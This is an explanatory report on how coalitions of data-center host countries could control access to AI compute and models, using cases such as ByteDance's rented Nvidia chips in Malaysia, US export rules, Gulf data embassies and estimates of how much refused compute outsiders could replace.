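# Coalitions of host countries for controlling AI compute and model access

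## Chips, data centers, models and the countries that host them

A host-country coalition is a group of states that apply common conditions to the use of computing power or AI models on their territory. Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialized chips that companies install by the thousand in data centers. A data center's host country is the state where it is located. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites Oxford research that found data centers fit for advanced AI in only 32 countries. If enough of those countries agreed on whom to serve, they might influence who builds the most capable AI systems and who gets to use them.

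One deal in Malaysia involves most of the relevant parties. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, wants Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US law keeps out of China. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Aolani Cloud would install about 36,000 of the chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to use remotely. Aolani is a young Southeast Asian firm with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware noted that Aolani was then running about $100 million worth. Neither Nvidia nor Aolani saw a legal problem. Nvidia's spokesman said the export rules allowed such clouds "by design", and Aolani stressed that its customers owned none of the chips.

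In November 2026, the US government issued a rule on remote access to chips, and banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware that ByteDance was to use in Malaysia. According to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, bankers at five lenders had discussed withdrawing from the loan or not joining it because they feared breaking the rule.

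Four governments could have stopped the deal. Malaysia hosts the data center and controls its power supply and customs, but had declined to use these powers to restrict leasing. In June 2025, its trade ministry said that AI servers were not controlled items under the country's Strategic Trade Act and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions about leasing, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Singapore has authority over Aolani, which is based there, and over DBS, the bank arranging the loan. China could have forbidden ByteDance to rent abroad. The United States hosts neither the data center nor the customer, but Nvidia is an American company and US export law applies to its chips even after they leave the country. This makes the United States a supplier state, meaning one whose export law governs chips, or the tools for making them, wherever they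 end up. The United States interrupted the deal, and The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry was still asking Washington to clarify the new rule several days after it took effect.

### Training a model, running it and copying it

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers of advanced AI need thousands of these chips, connected by links fast enough for them to work as a single machine, in a data center with enough electricity and cooling to run them. The operator is the company that runs the data center and uses its chips or rents them out. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides who may use it. One firm can be both. The operator's role can also be split between companies. In a colocation center, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling,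 while a tenant brings the chips and may rent them to others.

To train a model, a developer passes large quantities of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and chips change those numbers little by little until the output improves. The finished numbers are the model weights, and running the model means applying them to a user's request. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. It adds that serving all of a model's users generally takes many times more compute than training it did, but that serving any one user takes far less. A government trying to find a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far) during training can therefore look for a large, concentrated computing job, while finding everyone who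 runs a finished model may require detecting quite small amounts of computing.

Control over access to a model depends on where its weights are. When a developer offers a model as an online service, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and the developer can cut off a customer at any time. When a developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone can download a copy and run it without further permission. Anyone who steals the weights can do the same. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues doubt that governments could reliably find every deployment of a given model, and they argue that governments need rules on development as well as deployment.

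Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to train a model there and carry its weights home. Because the chips stayed in the data center, a law about shipping chips did not apply. Anyone who wanted to stop the training had to act while it was running and needed power over the data center or the people in it.

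### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues wrote the standard version of the argument for controlling AI through compute, though they credit T. Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. They compare the inputs to AI on four properties.

Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI needs big buildings and a great deal of power. A data center in Iowa, an example of the kind used to train OpenAI's leading 2023 model, GPT-4, probably drew more than 100 megawatts, and one estimate puts the number of centers in that class at only about 140 worldwide in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most simply by cutting its power, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to another. It is quantifiable, since chips have known specifications and an inspector can count them. Its supply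 is also concentrated in a few firms. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for the more advanced grades of chip in 2020, ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center graphics processors.

Data and algorithms are harder to control than compute. Once someone publishes an algorithm, others can copy it for almost nothing, so a government achieves little by removing the original. The paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. It rates compute high on all four properties and algorithms low on detectability and excludability. It also rates trained models low on detectability, but high on concentration because few developers work at the frontier.

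The market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and the paper acknowledges that the supply chain could change. It also lists ways that controlling compute could become less effective: better algorithms could reduce the compute needed, some narrow but dangerous models need little compute anyway, and customers could respond to controls by smuggling or by building their own supply chain.

The general argument that compute is governable covers a further difficulty for host countries only briefly. Whoever possesses a chip, normally an operator, can deny others its use, while a government can do so only through laws that bind the operator. A government that can count chips also may not know who uses them. A data center that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide, but it looks the same from outside whether the customer is a local bank or ByteDance. Compute is governable in the sense that someone can always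 switch it off, but a given state may not be able to make that person do so, or know when to.

### What export law covers

So far, states have regulated AI chips mostly through export law. An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses.

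BIS's *What is a reexport?* defines a re-export as the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. US law claims authority over re-exports too, so a Malaysian company that sends American chips on to Thailand may need US permission, even though neither the company nor the shipment's route is in the United States. US law also claims authority over some foreign-made goods, such as those in which controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value.

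An end-use control depends on what the item is for, so chips that can go to a country freely for one purpose need a license for another. BIS (2025) applied this idea to AI in a policy statement, warning that access to advanced chips for training models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries, and so might require a license. Other controls depend on the user. BIS (2026) restates in guidance that advanced chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a license even if the company takes delivery elsewhere.

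ByteDance's arrangement fit none of these categories, because it was renting computing capacity rather than buying chips, and nobody was shipping chips to China. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, recounts that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The rule of November 2026 extends export controls to such renting above a certain scale, but WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports all of the rule.

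A host country could license, cap or forbid the renting of chips through an ordinary domestic statute, because the company renting them out operates on its soil and uses its electricity grid. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exporting, re-exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips, but this requirement does not cover chips that stay in the country and serve customers abroad.

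### Who leads the coalition, and whom it is meant to stop

If Malaysia alone had refused ByteDance, the company could have turned to Indonesia, where it was also in talks over more than 7,000 Blackwell chips. This is the basic case for host countries to act as a group. Such groups can form in different ways, and the source of their power depends on how they form.

In a supplier-led coalition, a state that controls chips or chipmaking tools recruits host countries and offers them supply if they accept conditions on its use. Pax Silica, the US-led group founded in December 2025, is the closest example. The leader can punish a member by withholding the next shipment, and the rules will tend to serve the leader's purposes. In a host-formed coalition, the members pool their authority over land, electricity and operators and set the terms themselves, perhaps against the wishes of the supplier state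 whose chips they depend on. A regional coalition joins neighbors. Customers who chose Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the country's new data centers, for its cheap power and undersea cables would presumably look next at nearby places with similar attractions, so the absence of neighbors would hurt the coalition first. The categories overlap, since a supplier state could recruit a whole region. A regional coalition limits membership to one area, however, and customers who can tolerate some distance may leave it.

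These groups may also have different aims. A coalition might target a rival state, particular companies, or dangerous training runs regardless of who conducts them, and a membership that is sufficient for one of these aims can be entirely inadequate for another.

If a Southeast Asian coalition turned away every Chinese customer, China would lose about 18% of its computing capacity. This figure is based on an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that data centers abroad would provide about 24% of China's capacity by the end of the year, with roughly three-quarters of that in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays Deutsche Welle. The loss might hurt more than the percentage suggests, because the rented chips include Blackwells that China cannot lawfully import, but it would hinder Chinese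 AI rather than stop it.

Restrictions on named companies are narrower and in some ways easier to apply, because any operator can check a list. In November 2026 the US government blacklisted seven firms with ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that it suspects of diverting chips to China. Malaysia's investment agency prepared a notice advising every data center operator in the country not to host or serve them, as The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reported. But a company can rent through a different legal entity. The Chinese developer whose engineers carried the hard drives first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary, then registered a Malaysian entity after the data center asked for one, in the hope of less scrutiny.

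Stopping dangerous training runs, whoever conducts them, is the hardest of the three aims. A coalition with this aim must be able to refuse American and Chinese developers too, but companies from those two countries operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work, according to research that ITU cites. The coalition must also know what a computing job is doing, whereas the other two aims require it only to know whose job it is.

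### Four tests for a coalition

Whether host countries can control AI depends heavily on what they target. Any particular coalition can be judged on four points, which the Malaysian cases illustrate.

*Coverage* is whether the coalition contains enough compute. How much is enough depends on leakage, the share of refused demand that countries outside the coalition meet. Malaysia has more than half of the data center capacity under construction in its part of Southeast Asia, according to the market intelligence firm DC Byte, cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. That is a large regional share, but it matters little for a customer who is willing to rent in the Gulf.

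A coalition has *authority* if its members are legally and physically able to refuse. Host countries seldom lack the physical ability, since their police can reach the data centers, but they may lack the legal power. Malaysia's notice on the seven firms, for example, was only advice, and the government did not expect to put its data center bill before parliament until 2027. Supplier states are in nearly the opposite position, because they have ample legal power but depend on others to disconnect chips that have already arrived.

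*Detection* means seeing a breach when it happens. Malaysia's record on this is poor, for understandable reasons. The trade ministry said in November 2026 that it did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post explained that operators had never had to disclose them, that most operators were bound by confidentiality agreements, and that colocation landlords may not know who the final users are. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was running Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian group. YTL replied that it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity, and called reports that its centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". Both accounts could be accurate, because a landlord can comply with every rule that applies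 to it while a tenant two contracts away serves a customer the government would have refused.

The remaining test is *durability*, meaning whether members stay in the coalition and keep enforcing its rules once that becomes expensive. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit (RM60 billion), followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. Malaysia therefore has a lot to lose if American chips stop coming, and the Rakyat Post reported on November 26 that Nvidia had told two server makers to halt shipments there. Malaysia also has a lot to lose if Chinese customers and investors go elsewhere.

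## Finding out who can cut off a data center or a model

The four governments that could have stopped ByteDance's deal in Malaysia held roles that exist at almost any AI data center: the host country, the operator's home state, the supplier state and the developer's home state. Anyone judging a coalition has to identify which government holds each role at the sites that matter, because a country with many data centers may hold only the host role, and the coalition may need a different one.

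*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines control as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on those decisions. A government can have strong legal rights over a data center and still lack this kind of control, often because it cannot see what is happening inside.

### What each party can do, and how fast

A host country can block a data center before it is built by refusing it land, permits, a grid connection, water or cables. According to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia's Data Centre Expansion*, Saudi planners increasingly treat large data centers as industrial consumers and plan for them as part of the national power system. Once a site is running, the government can send inspectors, order the grid company to disconnect it, or have police seize the servers. Disconnection is quick, although backup generators can keep a site running until their fuel runs out or someone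 switches them off. It also affects every customer at the site, including any local banks and ministries that rent capacity there. To cut off one customer among hundreds, the government needs the operator's records and usually the operator's help. In November 2026, Malaysia did not yet have those records.

The operator can be far more selective. It knows who is paying, and it can close one account or stop one job in minutes, often from an office on another continent. Its home state can try to use this control by giving the company orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the nationality principle of international law lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Hosts claim authority under the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil. Both the United States and China have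 laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee data sovereignty against US authorities, even for data stored in France, according to *Sovereign Compute* in the personal newsletter ciphertalk.

However, the home state would need a law that covers shutting down servers, not just handing over data. The company might challenge a shutdown order in court, or the host might forbid local staff to comply. A colocation landlord is less useful to its home state than a cloud provider, since it can cut a tenant's power but cannot log in to the tenant's machines.

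A supplier state cannot directly shut down a data center abroad. Officials in Washington can refuse licenses for the next shipment of chips and for the spare parts that keep an installation running, but chips already installed in Johor will keep working. The pressure builds over months as parts fail, and over years as competitors install newer generations. Threatening to penalize those who deal with the data center works faster, as the banks' reaction to the US rule of November 2026 showed. The supplier state's power also lasts only as long as nobody else sells comparable chips.

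A developer that offers its model as an online service can suspend accounts at once, and its home state can order it to do so. In June 2026, the United States issued an export-control order that, according to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. The developer loses this power once someone else has the weights. If it stores a copy of them in a foreign data center, whoever controls the servers there may be able to take that copy. A customer who loses one model can also switch to another, which is usually easier than finding another data center.

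### Who has these powers today

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three levels at which a country might control AI compute: how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the firms whose chips run there. These levels correspond fairly well to the host country, the operator's home state and the supplier state. The scheme covers infrastructure, so it leaves out developers. To see where countries stand at each level, they studied the public cloud data centers of nine leading providers, which together have about 70% of the global market.

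The answer differs greatly depending on whether one looks at where a data center is, who operates it or who made its chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centers, and found AI chips in 132 of them. Those 132 were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training models and nine had only chips for running them. The EU had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22, so the EU and the United States are about equal by location. If a country must also have domestic companies operating its data centers, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, which probably leaves even those European countries dependent on an American supplier.

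Counting regions can mislead because regions vary in size. The United States has only a fifth of the regions with AI chips, but about 54% of the world's compute capacity, according to a Synergy Research Group estimate that Richardson and colleagues cite. The census also omits smaller local cloud providers. Hawkins and colleagues say that which level matters most depends on what a government is trying to achieve. The nationality of operators matters a lot to a coalition that wants to turn particular customers away, because operators are the ones who can refuse them.

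Richardson and colleagues examined operators in more detail. In 2024, they searched 193 countries for data center projects outside the United States, first with an AI search tool and then with ordinary searches, and reviewed every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. Where they could, they recorded who ran each project, who paid for it and who supplied the hardware. Few projects' chip counts are public, so they used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity.

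Foreign companies or governments took part in 537 of the 775 projects, which is 69%, though the paper prints 68%. American companies had some role, as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier, in only 27% of projects, but those projects accounted for 68% of total investment and 93% of investment in projects with reported AI uses. American companies operated 18% of projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment and 56% of investment in AI projects. Chinese companies operated projects accounting for 5% of total investment, most of it inside China, and domestic operators accounted for 11%.

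The researchers use these numbers to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. If 54% of capacity is in the United States and American companies operate 48% of the rest, the total is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%. The same calculation for AI data centers gives about 80%.

These totals are uncertain. They combine a share of capacity at home with a share of investment abroad, and the investment includes projects not yet built. No operator was identified for 36% of the value. Among projects with a known operator, American firms had about 75%, and using that share would raise the worldwide total to nearly 90%. But well-known American firms are the easiest to find in public sources, so the unidentified operators may well be local. Equinix counts as an operator by default, although it is mainly a colocation landlord, and the US government could do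 less through a landlord than through a cloud provider. The search also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf deals of 2025.

Still, American operators' lead is probably too large for these problems to reverse. The World Bank similarly estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud computing exports. This is awkward for a coalition of host countries, because roughly half of the investment on their combined territory may depend on companies that also have to obey the US government.

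Hosts still have some power. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim to a data center gives actual control only when backed by enforcement power, company cooperation and suitable international agreements, and hosts are well placed to enforce their claims. About 12% of the projects ran into delays, cancellations or similar trouble, and political or regulatory problems in the host country were among the most common causes. In the Netherlands, environmental rules repeatedly hindered projects. Host governments can evidently obstruct data centers, sometimes without meaning to.

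### Data embassies

Some hosts are offering to give up part of their authority by allowing data embassies. A data embassy is a data center, or a section of one, located in one country but subject to the laws of another. Estonia arranged the first in 2017, to keep critical government data in Luxembourg, and Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. According to *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies With Publication of Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025), these data embassies needed their own bilateral agreements because the Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, did not seem sufficient for a stand-alone data center.

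In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would turn this kind of special arrangement into a general offer. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types of hub:

- A *private hub* is for the sole use of a "guest country", meaning a foreign state that has signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia. The guest country's laws apply there.
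- An *extended hub* belongs to an operator that hosts services for itself or its subscribers, again under the laws of a guest country.
- A *virtual hub* belongs to a Saudi-based provider with foreign customers. Each customer's content is subject to the laws of a foreign state that the kingdom has approved, and the two governments do not necessarily need an agreement.

If the United States became a guest country, an American cloud company could therefore run an extended hub in Riyadh under American law.

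The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that Saudi authorities could act against a virtual hub if they reasonably thought hosting certain content might harm the kingdom or another state. The Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased. Even then, a virtual hub would keep its privileges for 120 days. For private and extended hubs, the bilateral agreement would set the period, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*.

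Consultation on the draft closed in May 2025. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* listed it as not in force a year later, and no report of its enactment had appeared by late November 2026. Others have copied the idea in the meantime. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, wanted foreign governments to keep their data in "digital embassies" on its infrastructure.

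A host might want this because foreign customers worry about local law. Some of the analysts Computer Weekly cites also expected the Saudi draft to help the kingdom obtain American chips. But a host that signs such an agreement keeps mainly its drastic powers and gives up the routine ones, such as inspection and rules about customers, which a coalition would need most of the time. This may not matter if the guest country also belongs to the coalition, since it can apply the common rules itself. Otherwise, members would have to insist on an exception for coalition rules in every embassy agreement they sign.

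### A Gulf campus with an American operator, chips and model

Suppose an American company runs a large data center campus in a Gulf state, with American chips, to serve an American developer's model. Real projects come close to this. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi under a deal with the United States. *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the American developer xAI and the Saudi company Humain, working in partnership, are deploying xAI's Grok model in Saudi Arabia and developing large-scale infrastructure.

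The table shows what each government could stop at the imaginary campus. The timings are estimates based on how each lever works, not on records of past shutdowns. They assume that the government has already decided to act and has the legal power to do so.

| Government and lever | Within a day | Within a month | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf host, through power, permits and police | All computing at the site | Named customers, after an inspection; all use by the operator, if police seize the servers | Any expansion; the operator's presence in the country |
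| United States, through the operator | Any single customer or job, or all of them | Software support and the work of American staff | The company's whole involvement in the site |
| United States, through chip exports | Shipments that have not left yet, but no running job | Replacement parts and planned additions | Access to newer generations of chips |
| United States, through the developer | Accounts, and use of the model at the site | Access through resellers | Access to all later models |
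| Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made | Nothing at the site | Some deliveries | Access to newer generations of chips |

The United States has three rows because it fills three of the four roles, and it can choose among them to suit its purpose. To remove one customer, it would go to the operator or the developer. Restricting chip exports suits a longer dispute. Hawkins and colleagues cite research that the compute needed to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. On that trend, a campus just big enough for a frontier training run would have only a sixteenth of the necessary compute after two years without new chips. It could still do harm, though, because it would keep the capabilities it already had. Egan cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, so after the same two years the campus could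 train a model as capable as today's frontier models with an eighth of the compute.

Every government with an entry in the first column can stop something on its own, but normal operation requires all of them to cooperate, or at least not interfere. So neither the host government nor the US government can keep the campus running normally if the other wants it closed.

These powers would change if one part of the arrangement were different. If a local company such as Humain ran the campus, the United States would lose its direct way to stop individual customers and would have to rely on conditions attached to chip licenses. If the model were open-weight, its developer could no longer cut off access. If the campus were an extended hub under the Saudi draft law, the host would lose much of its legal power to inspect the site or exclude a customer, but the grid company could still turn off the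 electricity.

### Whether the power to deny is worth having

Some people doubt that the host has much leverage. If the Gulf government seized the campus, it would own an enormous number of chips, but the American engineers would leave, the operator would revoke passwords and stop software updates, the developer would withdraw its model, and nobody would deliver spare parts. The government might struggle to run the data center. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues more generally that rules with no fallback capacity "can be disregarded precisely when they matter most". It recommends that countries pool enough compute of their own to make their rules credible.

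But a government needs far less to deny someone else the use of a data center than to use it itself. It can stop a training run without spare parts, passwords or engineers, and so can an enemy with a missile. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* borrows the term "chokepoint effect" from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who use it for the ability to cut particular actors off from a central hub. They distinguish this from the ability to observe what passes through the hub. Neither requires being able to build a hub.

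The reply seems right, although it gives a single host less leverage than one might hope. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so after a shutdown they can resume elsewhere if they find enough free chips. A host acting alone therefore only delays them, and for how long depends on what other hosts do. The shutdown also does the host serious harm, since it loses the rent and probably the next shipment of chips, and other investors will notice. The chokepoint effect also requires the ability to cut off *particular* actors, which a host cannot do by switching off a substation.

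How much the skeptics' point matters therefore depends on what a coalition wants. Its members can stop a dangerous training run without having a chip industry. If they want guaranteed access to advanced AI for their citizens, they will need operators, staff and a supply of chips that no outside government can withdraw, because the power to switch off someone else's data center does not provide that access. In either case, a host can improve its position by requiring customer records and the power to exclude individual customers as conditions of the operator's permit. It has the best chance of getting these terms before construction starts, when the operator still needs land and a grid connection and the host loses little by refusing them.

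## Choosing members: how much computing power must be inside

A country's share of the world's compute can mean the chips on its territory or the chips its companies own. Location matters more to a host-country coalition, because members can deny access only to chips on their own soil. Published figures often don't distinguish between the two.

In a chart for investors, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), the bank MUFG writes that the United States "controls" about 75% of frontier AI compute, and gives China 15%, the EU less than 5% and all other countries 5%. The figures come from the Federal Reserve and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. They record where large clusters of chips are, not who owns or uses them.

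### Shares by location and by owner

The newest location figures come from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The remaining 18% or so went to other countries. The table compares these figures with the older count and the best figures for ownership.

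| What the figure counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of chip clusters, by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Compute supplied since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | At least 71% | About 11%, measured by power draw | Unclear |

The customs method nearly doubles the share of countries other than the United States and China, probably because lists of clusters miss smaller installations. China's share fell, which is odd because the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds, so a fuller count should have raised them. Smuggling may explain part of the fall, since customs records may place smuggled chips wherever someone last declared them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China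 through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, the usual yardstick.

The American share of new supply is also rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, which leaves 22% for China and all other countries combined.

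The ownership figure covers only five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their 71% is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, because they own many chips abroad and other firms own many of the chips in the United States. The figure for China is from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it, although they are among the heaviest users.

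Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but counts of buildings are as misleading as counts of cloud regions.

### What a joint refusal would cost American and Chinese developers

If every host except the United States and China refused to serve American developers, those developers would lose 18 of the 90 percentage points available to them, or 20%. This assumes, in the coalition's favor, that they had been using all of the compute in the refusing countries. American capacity would have to grow by 25% to make up the loss. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If American capacity grows at the same rate, it would make up the loss in about three months. With the 2025 cluster figures, it would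 take less than two months.

The leading developers could probably recover even faster, because Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is used by others, and the developers could outbid them for it. A refusal would hurt the developers more in serving users than in training, since many customers want data centers nearby. It could also badly disrupt a particular training run, but it would do little to limit American AI in the long term.

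Chinese developers are much more exposed. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China rents a fifth of its compute abroad. The share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, for compute suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and its estimates vary considerably. In April it put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third, out of a total that its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimates that China rents about 1 million of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to the Russian site ServerNews, which relays the South China Morning Post. The institute expects China to rent 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027, which would increase its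 exposure.

If Chinese developers lost a third of their frontier compute, the remainder would have to grow by half to replace it. The institute forecasts that China's compute without rentals will grow from 3.6 million to 6 million H100-equivalents in a year. At that pace, recovery would take nine or ten months, compared with three months for American developers. The same hosts applying the same rule would therefore do several times as much damage to Chinese developers as to American ones.

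### Measuring leakage

These calculations assume that nobody outside the coalition serves the customers it turns away. Leakage measures how far that assumption fails. If members refuse an amount of compute R, and countries outside the coalition supply an amount S of it instead, then

leakage = S ÷ R

and the customers' real loss is R − S.

Two possible coalitions would both target Chinese developers, who rent 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad. The first consists of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If about three-quarters of China's rented compute is in Southeast Asia, as the Institute for Progress estimates, these four countries could refuse at most 900,000 H100-equivalents. The second contains every host except the United States and China, and would refuse the full 1.2 million. The amounts that outsiders supply within a year are assumptions.

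| Members | Refused (R) | Supplied by outsiders (S) | Leakage | Loss, as a share of China's frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Southeast Asian hosts | 900,000 | 450,000 | 50% | About 13% |
| All hosts except the United States and China | 1,200,000 | 120,000 | 10% | 30% |

The larger coalition withholds only a third more compute than the Southeast Asian one, but it would delay China more than twice as long, because it includes the places where customers turned away by the smaller coalition would go next. ChinaTalk estimates that every additional tenth of China's rented compute that a US rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the Southeast Asian coalition would cause a delay of about four months and the larger one nine or ten.

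The assumed figure of 450,000 is plausible. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Three data centers in Johor hold about 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A coalition could therefore cover most of the known large sites by recruiting Malaysia alone. But the speed at which those sites filled suggests that another host with land, power and half-finished buildings could quickly replace many of them.

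In the larger coalition, all leakage runs through the United States and China. The American rule of November 2026 does not yet cover data centers on American soil, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects officials to close this gap. The US government can also let chips into China directly. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If those chips are about as powerful as an H100 and all of them arrive, they would replace all the computing power the four Southeast Asian hosts could refuse to provide, so even a coalition of nearly every host can leak completely if the main supplier state allows it.

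### How fast outsiders can build

In the longer run, leakage depends on new data centers. The best public estimates of how long these take to build are from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Its paper *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the economics of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

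The center's life-cycle value is its estimated revenue over twelve years, minus the costs of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, plus the value of whatever remains at the end. In the United States, this comes to about $10 billion. Inputs were then changed one at a time to see how much the value fell. Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the center waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own power plant, usually gas turbines. The data came from public sources, analysts' research and interviews with people in the industry.

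The countries differ most in the time from project approval to running chips. The UAE needs about 22 months and the United States 24. Most of the others need two to three years, including the United Kingdom at 34 months, but South Korea needs 40 months and Germany 42. Grid connections cause much of the difference. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, while developers in Germany face one of Europe's most congested grids.

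A year's delay costs an American center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and removing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million. Delay is so expensive because a full center of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month. Cheap land or labor has little effect because chips make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere.

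Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the loss from a delay at $178 million for three months, $353 million for six, $543 million for twelve and $877 million for eighteen. The second half-year adds $190 million and the third adds $334 million, with no obvious reason for the jump. The finding that delay is expensive seems much more reliable than any one of these figures.

The build times suggest how long a regional refusal would last. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on somewhat more than 200 megawatts. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, a 100-megawatt center would hold about 125,000 H100-equivalents. Four more 100-megawatt centers would therefore supply the 450,000 H100-equivalents that the Southeast Asian coalition still denied in the example above. If the UAE approved them on the day of the refusal, and the supplier state allowed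 the chips, they would open in just under two years. A coalition that leaves out a fast builder should probably plan on a delay of that length.

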